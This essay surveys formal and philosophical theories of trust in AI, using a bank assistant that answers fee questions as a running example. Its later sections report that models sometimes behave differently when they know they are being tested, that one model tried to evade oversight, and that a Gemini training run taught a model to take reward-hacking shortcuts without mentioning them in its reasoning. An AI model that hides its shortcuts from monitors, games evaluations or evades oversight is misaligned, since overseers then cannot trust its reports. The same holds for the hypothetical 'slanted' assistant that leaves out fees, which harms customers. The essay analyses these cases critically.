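### What goes wrong when trust is a product

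Importance has no effect on these decisions because it multiplies both situational trust and the threshold, so it cancels out. The agent cooperates whenever *U* × *T* is greater than *R* / (*C* + *T*). The agent with strict orders would have refused at any level of importance. If the importance is zero, situational trust and the threshold are both zero. Marsh writes that the agent will then always cooperate, but if the rule requires trust to exceed the threshold, it never will.

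Marsh also offers a threshold for urgent tasks, which divides by importance instead of multiplying by it. Importance then does affect the decision, and a more important task has a lower threshold. But dividing by an importance below 1 raises the threshold. In the first furniture case it would rise from 0.150 to 0.60, and the agent would turn down help that it accepts when the task is not urgent. Marsh calls this "problematic and paradoxical".

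Negative trust values cause a worse problem. Suppose the agent in the first case strongly distrusts the other, with *T* = −0.8, and nothing else changes. Situational trust falls to −0.32, as it should. But *C* + *T* is now −0.1, which makes the threshold −2. Since −0.32 is above −2, the agent cooperates with someone it strongly distrusts. If *T* were −0.7, *C* + *T* would be zero and the threshold would be undefined.

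Multiplying two negative numbers also causes a problem. If an agent dislikes the prospect of a task and distrusts its partner, its situational trust comes out positive. Marsh suggests reading this as trust that the partner will *not* carry out the unwanted task. That reading may be sensible, but under the rule the positive value would still be a reason to cooperate on the task.

Even with positive numbers, the product is hard to interpret. Multiplying fractions gives a smaller number, so a general trust of 0.63 became a situational trust of 0.252 although nothing had gone wrong. The thesis informally calls general trust the probability that an agent will behave as if it trusts another, but general trust can take negative values such as −0.8, which a probability cannot.

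Marsh recognises the problems with negative numbers and multiplication, and recommends deciding how an agent should behave in extreme cases before choosing the algebra to match. Marsh also put the formulas into simple agents that played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. This showed that a program can use the formulas to make decisions, but not that the resulting numbers measure trust.

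The bank's customer would find Coleman's numbers easier to supply than Marsh's, because they are a percentage and two sums of money that the customer can later compare with what happened. An importance of 0.5 is much harder to interpret, and so is finding out that it should have been 0.7. The advantage of Marsh's approach is that trust is based on a record and can differ between tasks. A program acting for the customer could keep a separate record for each kind of question, which would give its trust the specificity that Lee and See ask for. It would still have to decide which earlier questions are similar to the new one, which is difficult with a language model because it may answer a question correctly and then get a rewording of it wrong.

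### The reasons behind the number

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) object to reducing trust to a probability. They argue that trust is a set of beliefs about the trustee and the circumstances, and that the probability follows from those beliefs. They were replying mainly to the economist Oliver Williamson, who had argued that the word "trust" adds nothing to an analysis of commercial risk. They concede that Williamson would be right if trust were only a probability.

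One of their examples is a father who worries whether a boy from his son's school is safe company for his daughter. He will ask his son about the boy's character, upbringing and morals rather than for a probability, because he can judge from the answers how worried to be. A theory of trust should explain why these facts matter while the boy's artistic talent and the colour of his car do not. A theory that begins with the probability does not explain this difference.

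Castelfranchi and Falcone define trust relative to a goal of the trustor and an action by which the trustee would bring it about. Three beliefs are central:

- Competence: the trustee is able to produce the result.
- Disposition: the trustee will actually do it.
- Dependence: the trustor needs the trustee, or is at least better off relying on the trustee than not.

If the trustee has a mind, the belief about disposition requires the trustor to think that the trustee intends to act, will not change its mind, and is confident that it can act. Castelfranchi and Falcone also allow a trustee without a mind, in which case the trustor need only believe that it will do what the trustor needs. The bank's assistant can therefore be a trustee whether or not it has intentions.

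The goal matters because the same trustee may be competent for one goal but not another. A customer who wants to know the fee for repaying a loan today needs an assistant that can read a contract. One who wants to know whether to repay the loan needs an assistant that can also take account of savings, income and other debts. Either customer depends on the assistant only weakly if they can read the loan agreement themselves, but strongly if they cannot understand it and have nobody else to ask.

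### Two assistants that are right equally often

Two hypothetical assistants are each right 95% of the time. One is honest but sometimes misreads a table of fees. The other reads every table correctly, but its instructions lead it to leave out certain fees that the bank would prefer not to mention. The invented figures below use Castelfranchi and Falcone's method of multiplying the strengths of the trustor's beliefs about opportunity, ability and disposition.

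| | Misreading assistant | Slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity: it has the right documents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ability: it can read them | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Disposition: it will state what it finds | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Useful remedy | Better training on fee tables | New instructions, outside audits |

Coleman's rule treats the assistants alike, since the odds are 19 to 1 for both. But more training on fee tables would not help the slanted assistant, which already reads them perfectly, and new instructions about honesty would not help the misreading assistant. If the bank doubled its fees, it would have more to gain from silence about them, and the slanted assistant might get worse, while the misreading assistant would probably make as many mistakes as before.

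Castelfranchi and Falcone also separate trust in the trustee's own powers from trust in the surrounding conditions. If 5% of the loan agreements were missing from the assistant's document store, the bank should add them, because training the assistant or auditing its instructions would not help. Better conditions can also reduce how much trust the customer needs. Suppose the bank promised to refund part of any fee its assistant misstated, so that a wrong answer cost the customer 200 euros instead of 400. The ratio of loss to gain would fall from 20 to 10, and unchecked reliance on either assistant would pass Coleman's test. The refund would also give the bank less reason to slant the answers.

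A defender of probability could reply that it can represent all of this. Instead of a single *p*, the customer could use one probability for when the bank gains from an error and another for when it does not. This is a good reply to the charge that probability cannot express reasons, but it means abandoning the claim that trust is a single number. The customer must also decide which conditions to include, and beliefs about competence and disposition guide that decision.

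Castelfranchi and Falcone go further and say that people may reasonably make different decisions when the probability of success is the same but the reasons for it differ. Someone might rely on a gifted colleague for a nearly impossible task but not on a mediocre colleague for an easy one, even if both were equally likely to succeed. Castelfranchi and Falcone support this with everyday remarks of that kind and report no experiment. The probability is enough for a customer who only wants to answer today's question and cares only about the sums of money, but the bank needs the reasons because it has to repair the assistant.

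Castelfranchi and Falcone's degree of trust is also closer to a probability than their title suggests. They calculate it by multiplying the strengths of several beliefs, which they assume are independent. Suppose that an assistant is able to answer 90% of questions correctly and is disposed to answer 90% honestly. If these are independent, it gives a correct and honest answer 81% of the time. If they aren't, the figure could be anywhere from 80%, when the two kinds of failure never coincide, to 90%, when they always do. Castelfranchi and Falcone note that someone who trusts a partner's abilities will also trust the partner to find opportunities and deal with obstacles, which is a reason to doubt that the beliefs are independent.

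Castelfranchi and Falcone also depart from Coleman's rule, under which a high enough probability of success can justify risking any loss. They add a limit on acceptable damage, so a trustor can refuse to risk losing a home, for example, however unlikely the loss and however large the gain. A person with calibrated trust can therefore still misjudge risk, for example by correctly believing that an assistant is right 95% of the time but staking too much on its answer.

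The evidence behind someone's trust also depends on how they encounter the trustee. *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (Genco, 2024) gives the example of a person who trusts a program bought from its official website but not a pirated copy with identical code. In Genco's logic, an agent trusts a program for a task only if it knows that there is evidence in the program's favour. An agent that does not know that two descriptions refer to the same program may therefore trust it under one description and not the other. Customers may likewise trust the bank's assistant but not an anonymous chatbot that runs on the same foundation model. Their caution could be justified even if they knew about the shared model, because the two products may have different instructions and documents.

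### A logic that can express trust

Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, turn this theory into a formal logic. They wanted a program to check statements about trust, for instance when a driver has to decide how far to rely on a self-driving car. Their logic extends an existing logic for systems that move from state to state with known probabilities.

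They illustrate it with a game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice withholds her money, nothing changes. If she invests it with Bob, he turns the 15 dollars into 40 and can then either share, so that each has 20, or keep everything. If both care only about their own money, Bob will keep the 40 dollars, so Alice will withhold her 10. Huang and colleagues note that experiments have not confirmed this prediction.

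Alice has 10 dollars to gain and 10 to lose, so by Coleman's rule she should invest if she thinks Bob is more than 50% likely to share. The logic describes where that probability might come from.

Huang and colleagues give each player two possible strategies. An active Alice invests with probability 0.9 and a passive Alice with probability 0.3. Bob either always shares or always keeps. In the logic, one can then write a formula such as

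P≥0.8 (eventually *shared*)

This formula means that the probability of the game reaching a state in which Bob has shared is at least 0.8. If Alice is active and Bob always shares, the probability is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the formula is true. The probability is 0.3 if Alice is passive and 0 if Bob always keeps it, so the formula is false in both cases.

This formula takes Bob's strategy as given, but Alice has to guess it, so the formula does not yet express trust. Huang and colleagues therefore give each agent goals and an intention, and add operators for goals, intentions, capabilities and beliefs. A *preference function* records how likely one agent thinks another is to have a particular goal or intention. If Alice thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob intends to share the money and a 30% chance that he intends to keep it, her belief that he will share is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

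The trust operators are built from such beliefs. Alice has competence trust in Bob if she believes with a high enough probability that he can bring about the result, and disposition trust if she believes that he is willing to. Bob can always share once he has the 40 dollars, so only his disposition is in doubt. Alice depends on him weakly, because she could keep her 10 dollars but would be better off with 20. The logic can also express how trust develops, for example that one agent will eventually trust another with at least a certain probability.

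Huang and colleagues thus keep both the probability from Gambetta and Coleman and the reasons from Castelfranchi and Falcone. Alice can put her 0.7 into Coleman's rule, and that number comes from an explicit belief about what Bob intends.

### What a program would need in order to check it

To check whether such a formula is true, a program has to search a complete model of the system. The model must list the agents, the system's possible states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each result. It must also specify each agent's possible goals and intentions, what the agent can observe, and the probability it assigns to the other agents' possible goals and intentions.

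Even with a complete model, the general problem is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer for every model and every formula. This is because an agent's beliefs may depend on everything that has happened so far, and there is no limit to the number of possible histories. Huang and colleagues prove this result and identify restricted versions of the problem that a program can solve, some of them efficiently.

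A foundation model provides only part of what the checker needs. Given any text, a language model calculates a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. These probabilities resemble the ones in the game, though there are far too many to write out. But the model comes with no list of its goals and intentions, so the checker can't look up whether the bank's assistant intends to state the fee. The bank's instructions show what the bank wants, the training process shows what the developer rewarded, and anything the assistant tells a customer about its aims is just more generated text. All of these are evidence about how the assistant will behave, but none is the explicit state that the logic requires.

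An engineer could write a small model of the assistant with two possible intentions, "state the fee" and "play down the fee", estimate how often the assistant acts on each, and check formulas about those frequencies. The results would hold for the model, but they would hold for the assistant only if it behaved like the model, which the engineer would have to establish by testing.

Some researchers use language models to reason about trust without having to define explicit states. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a summary of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory and asked it to assess the trust between a fictional professor and a prospective PhD student. After the student missed a second deadline, GPT-4o judged that trust in the student's competence was fragile but that both were willing to improve the situation. In an earlier answer, it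 had attributed advice to the professor that the professor never gave. Unlike a formal check, this method cannot guarantee a correct answer.

In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) tested which theory of trust best matches a language model's internal representation of trust. They used only GPT-J-6B, a several-year-old open model. For each concept, such as willingness, they gave the model short stories in which one colleague shows that quality towards another, and stories in which the colleague shows the opposite. They took the difference in the model's average internal activity between the two sets of stories as the concept's direction, and compared it with the direction for trust. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite, the concepts they took from Castelfranchi and Falcone averaged 0.73, those from Marsh 0.70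 and those from Mayer and colleagues 0.45.

Mayer and colleagues score low largely because of one concept, risk, which scored −0.85. Without risk, their average would be about 0.62. The 1995 model does not count risk among the trustee's qualities, so there is little reason to expect risk to resemble trust. The ranking therefore depends partly on which concepts the researchers assigned to each theory. The stories were also about trust between two people, so the bank's customer cannot learn anything about an assistant's aims from the result.

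The customer, or more realistically an auditor, can still use the distinction between competence and disposition without seeing any internal states. The auditor could collect the assistant's wrong answers about fees and count how many are too high and how many are too low. If the two are about equally common, the assistant is probably misreading the documents. If nearly all the errors make borrowing look cheaper than it is, the auditor should read the bank's instructions, but should also check the dates on the contracts. An assistant that relies on documents from before a rise in fees would make the same one-sided errors without being told to.

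## Trust as the belief that a system will keep a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in terms of a *contract*, meaning any stated or implied behaviour that people find useful. On this definition, people trust an AI system to keep a particular contract, rather than trusting it in general. Similarly, an auditor who counts an assistant's wrong answers has to know what the assistant was supposed to do.

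They wrote mainly for researchers on explainable AI, who often say that explanations build trust but seldom define trust. Three years later, Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) found a similar imbalance in *Trust in AI*. Of the 329 papers they reviewed, they filed 53 under explainability, transparency and interpretability, and 16 under theories and definitions of trust.

### The definitions

The definitions of Jacovi and colleagues concern a human *H*, an AI model *M* and a contract *C*:

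- *M* is trustworthy to *C* if it is capable of maintaining *C*.
- *H* trusts *M* to keep *C* if *H* perceives *M* as trustworthy to *C* and accepts vulnerability to *M*'s actions.
- *H* distrusts *M* to keep *C* if *H* perceives *M* as not trustworthy to *C* and therefore does not accept that vulnerability.
- *H*'s trust is warranted if *M*'s trustworthiness causes it. This holds if it is theoretically possible to change *M*'s capability to maintain *C* in such a way that *H*'s trust changes too. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted.
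- *H*'s distrust is warranted if *M*'s lack of trustworthiness causes it.

For the bank's assistant, the contract might be to state the early repayment fee on this customer's loan correctly under the current terms. The context is part of the contract, so the assistant could be trustworthy for this contract but not for a similar one covering business loans. A customer who has never wondered whether the assistant can do this neither trusts nor distrusts it, because both require a belief.

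Like most definitions of trust, this one requires that the trustor have something to lose. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that an experiment measures neither trust nor trustworthiness if it asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task. They examined seven collections of test questions that researchers were using to study explanations of language models, and judged that only two or three had both real stakes and tasks laborious enough for people to depend on the model's help.

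A person can trust a system to keep one contract and expect it to break another, so a single level of trust cannot describe every attitude towards a system. Jacovi and colleagues quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who was positive that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally confident that it would crash on long ones.

### A classifier that is right half the time

Whether people can trust a model to be correct depends on more than its overall accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right 50% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. If it is right on 90% of one half of the cases and 10% of the other, anyone who knows which half is which can rely on it for the first half. Because there are only two classes, they can also reverse its answers in the second half and be right 90% of the time throughout. An explanation that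 revealed this pattern would make the model useful even though its answers stayed the same.

Jacovi and colleagues infer that trust in a model's correctness is really trust that the user can access the patterns that separate its correct answers from its mistakes. This view is close to the appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis favour, but it goes slightly too far as a definition, since someone can reasonably trust a model that is right 99.9% of the time without knowing any pattern in its errors.

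The bank's assistant could have such a pattern. Suppose that 80% of questions concern recent loans, on which it is right 99.5% of the time, and 20% concern older loans, on which it is right only 77% of the time. The average is still 95%. A customer who knows only the average should check every answer, which gives an average gain of 14 euros. The bank could tell customers about the pattern with one sentence on the screen. Those with recent loans could then act without checking, those with older loans could check, and the average gain would rise to 16.40 euros.

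A contract can cover something other than correct answers. A medical model may be too inaccurate for diagnosis but still reveal correlations that researchers can investigate, which makes it trustworthy under a more modest contract. Jacovi and colleagues also suggest turning the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI into contracts, such as contracts to protect personal data and not to discriminate.

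### Whose commitment it is

The idea of a contract comes from philosophy. Katherine Hawley argued in 2014 that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Suppose a commuter always leaves home when she hears her neighbour's car start. If the neighbour takes a day off, she may be late for work, but he has not betrayed her trust, because he never made a commitment to start his car at that time. Jonathan Tallant later developed Hawley's account under the name "contractual trust".

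In Hawley's account, the commitment belongs to the trustee. A model cannot commit to anything, so Jacovi and colleagues assign the obligation to the developer, although the model's behavior determines whether the contract is kept. They chose the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer has a duty to deliver what users have been led to expect.

Jacovi and colleagues' formal definition of trustworthiness mentions only capability, not duty or willingness. The slanted assistant is a problem for this definition, because its model can state the fees that the bank's instructions lead it to leave out. Jacovi and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that an AI has no intent of its own and that the developer's intent shows in what the model is capable of. The reply works if the trustee is the whole product, including its instructions, since that product cannot state the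 fees. If the trustee is company A's foundation model, it counts under the definition as trustworthy to a contract that it breaks every day. "Capable of maintaining" therefore has to mean something like "will maintain in ordinary use".

### What causes the trust

The account's most original requirement is that trust have the right cause. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a product with a well-made interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so a good interface is some evidence of a good model. But a user who trusts the model because of the interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even while the model performs well. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

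Warranted trust can have two kinds of cause. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its decisions, and that process has to match the user's existing idea of good reasoning. A doctor earns this kind of trust by citing respectable studies for a diagnosis. The patient doesn't have to understand the studies, only to know that they are respectable and support the diagnosis. A simple model doesn't necessarily earn intrinsic trust. A small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a few yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow, but a user who doesn't know how an expert would approach the problem can't tell whether the tree's method is sound.

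*Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as trust in the evaluation. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, results from real use, or a test set (questions with known answers). A test set is less realistic than real use, but its makers can design it for a particular contract, for instance by including equal numbers of old and new loans.

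An evaluation supports extrinsic trust only if its test cases are accurate and resemble those the user will have, conditions do not change much afterwards, and the score measures whether the system keeps the contract. The last condition is hard to meet for a contract such as "treat applicants fairly", because fairness has several mathematical definitions and no model can satisfy all of them at once.

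The bank's customer might gain intrinsic trust by seeing that the assistant opened the right loan agreement and quoted the clause on early repayment. A consumer organisation's test of the assistant on 1,000 questions about fees could give the customer extrinsic trust. The bank's logo provides neither kind of trust, unless the bank would remove it from an assistant that began to fail.

### Measuring warrant in three steps

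Nobody can tell whether trust is warranted just by asking people how much they trust a system. Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment:

1. Measure people's trust.
2. Change the system's real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

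The bank could run this experiment with invented loans and small cash prizes, so that participants have something to lose but nobody pays a real fee. After 20 questions, with the correct answers shown, each participant estimates how many of the assistant's next 100 answers will be right. The bank then cuts off the assistant's access to current contracts for a randomly chosen half of the participants, which lowers its accuracy from 95% to 70%. Everyone estimates again after 20 more questions. The bank uses the other half to measure how much estimates drift when the assistant stays the same.

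Participants should learn the right answers. Otherwise, their trust would probably stay the same, but only because they had no evidence that the assistant had become less capable. The handicapped assistant should also look the same as before. If it became slower or wrote shorter answers, participants might lose trust for that reason, and researchers would mistake a reaction to its manner for a reaction to its capability.

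Four participants might respond like this:

| Participant | Estimate at 95% accuracy | Estimate at 70% accuracy | Warranted? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 70% | Yes | Both times |
| Ben | 99% | 90% | Yes | Neither time |
| Carla | 95% | 95% | No | Only before the change |
| David | 99% | 99% | No | Neither time |

Jacovi and colleagues treat "calibrated" as another name for "warranted", but the examples of Ben and Carla show that the two can differ. Ben's trust responds to the assistant's capability but is too high both times, and his first estimate leads him to act without checking when he should check. Carla's trust doesn't respond at all, but with her estimate of 95% she checks every answer. That is the best choice both before and after the change, so her unwarranted trust costs her nothing. If her estimate were high enough for her to stop checking, as David's is,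 it would cost her a great deal. With the fees of the earlier example, David loses 106 euros per question at 70% accuracy.

The written definition is also weaker than the experiment, because it requires only that some change in capability could *theoretically* change the user's trust. Even David would presumably stop trusting an assistant that gave irrelevant answers to every question, so nearly all trust would count as warranted. The experiment avoids this by measuring how much trust changes, but the result depends on how severe the handicap was. A better measure would divide the change in trust by the change in accuracy. Ben's estimate fell by 9 points when accuracy fell by 25, a ratio of 0.36, while Ana's ratio is 1 and Carla's is 0.

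### Expectations as a set of possible systems

*A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) adopts the idea of a contract and asks how a person becomes more or less confident that a system will keep it. It proposes that people hold *mental models*, rough ideas of what a system can do, what it is trying to achieve and how it goes about it. People are usually unsure which model is right, so they hold several and consider some more likely than others. They also have an idea of how someone ought to do the task, which serves as the contract.

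The person's confidence that the system will keep the contract is an average over these mental models:

P(kept) = sum over all models of P(kept if the model is true) × P(the model is true)

Trust rises with this probability. Suppose the bank's customer thinks there is a 70% chance that the assistant reads her own loan agreement, in which case it would be right 99% of the time, and a 30% chance that it only repeats the bank's standard terms, in which case it would be right 60% of the time. Her confidence that an answer is right is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 87%.

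Zahedi and colleagues assume that people update these beliefs by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to whichever model made the observed result more likely. If the assistant's first answer is right, the customer's confidence rises from 87% to 91%. If it is wrong, her confidence falls to 62%, because a mistake is 40 times as likely from an assistant that repeats standard terms as from one that reads her agreement. One mistake therefore changes her confidence much more than one success does, even though she is rational.

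In this framework, trust is appropriate when the person's probability that the system will keep the contract equals the real one. This is calibration applied to a contract. Ben's mistake counts as a mistake under this definition, though not under the causal one. But Carla's trust before the change would count as appropriate, although she was right only by luck. The bank would want to know both whether its customers' probabilities are right and whether they are right only by luck.

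The framework's rule for when to rely on a system closely resembles Coleman's, except that turning down the system's help may also bring a loss. The framework is more distinctive in dividing the mental model into Lee and See's performance, process and purpose, and in measuring process by how closely the system's way of doing the task matches the person's idea of the best way.

Zahedi and colleagues tested the framework on 123 people recruited online, who played employees advising their company on whether to buy a robot. Participants read about a task, answered a trust questionnaire, watched one of six videos of the robot at work and answered the questionnaire again.

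| What varied | Good video | Bad video |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The robot lifts a heavy block: trust rose | It fails to lift the block: trust fell |
| Process | It takes the block within easy reach: trust rose | It moves other blocks to get at a buried one: trust rose |
| Purpose | It helps the participant's friend win a contest: trust rose | It helps the friend's rival: trust fell, but not significantly |

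The performance results match the framework's predictions and resemble a successful three-step test, since trust rose and fell with the robot's capability. The bad process video is harder to explain. Participants knew that the robot was supposed to do the task in the easiest way, yet they trusted it more after watching it break that part of the contract. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that seeing the robot succeed reassured people about its abilities and its goal, and that this outweighed the clumsy method. If so, the contract that mattered to participants was "get the block into the bowl", and an experimenter can't assume that people trust a system to follow all its instructions.

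The weak result for purpose is surprising, because a robot that helps the other side seems a clear case of betrayal. But only 18 people saw that video, too few to detect a modest fall in trust. The questionnaire also may not have measured the effect of betrayal, since all five of its statements about purpose are about faith that the robot will complete its task, and none is about whose side it is on. So although the study is good evidence that visible failure lowers trust, it provides little evidence that people overlook disloyalty.

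### When the developer changes the model

Jacovi and colleagues leave trust in the developer out of their definition. They describe trusting a model because of who made it as trust between people by proxy, and say that whether such trust is warranted is ill-defined, because people can fail those who trust them through no fault of their own. Someone who is able and willing to keep a promise may catch a cold and break it, and it is unclear whether to call that person trustworthy. Such excuses don't apply to a model, so they consider it fair to judge the model by its capability alone.

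This assumes that the model stays the same. Developers of foundation models frequently replace or retrain them, often without changing the product's name or appearance. Suppose the bank's assistant is right 99% of the time, and a careful independent test has convinced customers of this. They act without checking and gain 15.80 euros per question on average, one euro more than if they checked. Company A then updates its model, and the accuracy falls to 90%. A customer who still acts without checking now loses an average of 22 euros per question.

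That customer's trust was warranted on the day of the test. It had the right cause, but that cause was a model the chat window no longer uses. To be entitled to the same trust after the update, the customer has to believe something about the organisations involved, namely that someone at company A or at the bank would notice the drop and act on it.

One could consistently defend the exclusion by treating each version as a new trustee that must earn trust from the beginning, but customers rarely know which version they are using, so they would have to start again every day. The defence also leaves out the role that Jacovi and colleagues give to trust in people. They accept an expert's opinion as a source of extrinsic trust in a model, and add that what makes the expert trustworthy is a question of trust between people. A developer's safety team that tests each version before release is such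 an expert, though it has a stake in the result. If the team withholds bad versions, its decisions will make customers' trust in the product sensitive to the model's capability, as warrant requires.

The exclusion is therefore valid as a limit on what the definition covers, but not as a claim about where warranted trust comes from. A bank could apply the three-step test to the whole arrangement by secretly submitting a deliberately weakened version of the system for release and seeing whether anyone stops it.

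### The contract of a general-purpose model

A credit-scoring model does one thing, so its contract is fairly easy to write down. A foundation model answers questions on many subjects, and its users mostly assume a contract that nobody has stated. For example, a bank's customer may assume that the bank's AI assistant will mention it if paying in two instalments would avoid a fee, while the bank may have intended only that the assistant answer the question asked. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to be explicit about the contracts their models maintain to prevent such misunderstandings.

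Some developers have started to publish how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. Both documents call for honesty towards users, and both let a business that deploys a model restrict what the model will discuss, within limits. If company A had published such a document, a customer could treat "do not deceive me about the fee" as a stated term of the contract. The document would not include the fee itself or the duty to mention instalments. For those, the customer would need the loan agreement and the bank's instructions to the assistant, and banks seldom publish such instructions.

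These documents also describe aims, whereas the definition of trustworthiness concerns what a model can maintain. A customer can use a published rule against deception to identify a breach, but the rule is evidence that the model complies only to the extent that the developer has trained the model to follow it and tested the result.

Testing an open-ended contract is difficult because no test set can resemble everything users will ask. Models may also behave differently when tested. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* examined whether Google's models would covertly work against the people overseeing them, and reports that awareness of being tested sometimes made the models act more safely and sometimes less safely. When they acted less safely, a model might have concluded that the test measured its skill at deception and tried to pass. Such an evaluation could err in either direction,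 so the bank couldn't correct for this by subtracting a few points from the score.

### Written reasoning as a ground for trust

If evaluations are uncertain, intrinsic trust becomes more attractive, and many current models seem to offer a basis for it. Before answering, they write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language. The bank's assistant might write that the loan dates from 2023, that clause 7 applies and that the fee is therefore 1%. A customer can compare these steps with those a careful clerk would take.

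The comparison supports intrinsic trust only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) says that reading the chain of thought has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour, but warns that this may not hold under different training methods or in larger models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading laboratories, calls such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". According to the news site TNW (2026), the paper asked developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning and to consider the result when deciding whether to deploy the model. TNW also reports that when OpenAI's Astra model tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

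Google has published an example of how a model's written reasoning can fail to reflect its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in an online comment by Cheng (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. Meanwhile, features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

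If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone reading the reasoning could still have found most of the shortcuts, but would have missed about four times as many as before. Someone who only searched for suspicious words would have thought the model was improving.

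This exposes another gap in the definition of warranted trust, which requires trust to change when capability changes but doesn't specify the direction. A reader who judged this model by its vocabulary would have trusted it more as its conduct got worse. That trust meets the definition because it changes with the model's trustworthiness, but it is worse than trust that doesn't change at all. The definition should require trust and trustworthiness to rise and fall together.

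The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The result therefore does not justify dismissing written reasoning in general, and Dragan and Popa present it as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. But a chain of thought from a model trained under such a policy can look as sensible as one from a model trained without it. The customer cannot tell them apart by reading, and has to know how company A trained its model.

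The bank is in a better position because it has evidence that the model did not write. The assistant's search function keeps a log of the documents it retrieves. If the reasoning cites clause 7 of the customer's agreement and the log lists only a general leaflet, the bank knows that the citation is false. A matching log rules out that failure, but the model may still have ignored the clause when it composed the answer. To find out, the bank could change the fee in a copy of the agreement, ask the same question and see whether the answer changes with it.

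## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy if it can keep a contract, but they concede that a model cannot commit itself to anything. Many philosophers hold that, because a machine cannot commit itself, people can rely on it, as they rely on a bridge, but cannot trust it. They therefore think the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes no sense. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "trust", but it is also about whom a customer can fairly blame when a bank's AI assistant gets a fee wrong, and whether a reliable system could still lack something that people have reason to want from it.

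### Betrayal and disappointment

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance by how someone may reasonably react when let down. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier recalls Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had overslept, they could have felt disappointed but not betrayed, because he did not keep his hours for their sake. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill, so someone who trusts risks betrayal as well as disappointment.

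People often rely on others they no longer trust. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, neighbours may have no choice but to keep buying food there. They can rely on each other's fear of the new security guards without trusting each other. Goodwill alone does not make someone trustworthy either. Baier describes a well-meaning babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Parents leave some decisions to a babysitter, but they also trust him to recognise which decisions are not his to make.

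In 1996 Karen Jones accepted the emphasis on goodwill and added that the truster expects the trustee to be moved to act by the thought that someone is counting on them. She later dropped goodwill from her account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she concluded that the word covers too few cases if it means friendly feeling and explains nothing if it means any positive motive. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* repeats Onora O'Neill's counterexample to the goodwill view, that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Jones now holds that trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to do what that person expects.

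Hawley, whose account of commitment Jacovi and colleagues borrowed, explains trust without reference to motives. If a shelf gives way under a vase, the owner has no reason to feel betrayed, because the shelf had no commitment to hold anything. People can also be relied on without being trusted. Someone may rely on a partner to cook dinner every night, but if both know that the partner refuses to make it a matter of trust, a missed dinner is no betrayal.

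This account has counterexamples too. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports one from Andrew Kirton, about an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. He trusted his navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers followed their duty, and he felt betrayed even though they had kept their commitment. Philosophers therefore do not agree on what makes betrayal possible. The case against trusting machines does not depend on their agreement, as long as machines lack everything that might plausibly make betrayal possible.

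### The category mistake

The case can be set out as an argument:

1. To trust something, rather than merely rely on it, is to depend on it in a way that it could betray.
2. Only something with goodwill, other suitable motives or commitments can betray anyone.
3. AI systems have no goodwill, motives or commitments.
4. So nobody can trust an AI system, and no AI system is trustworthy.

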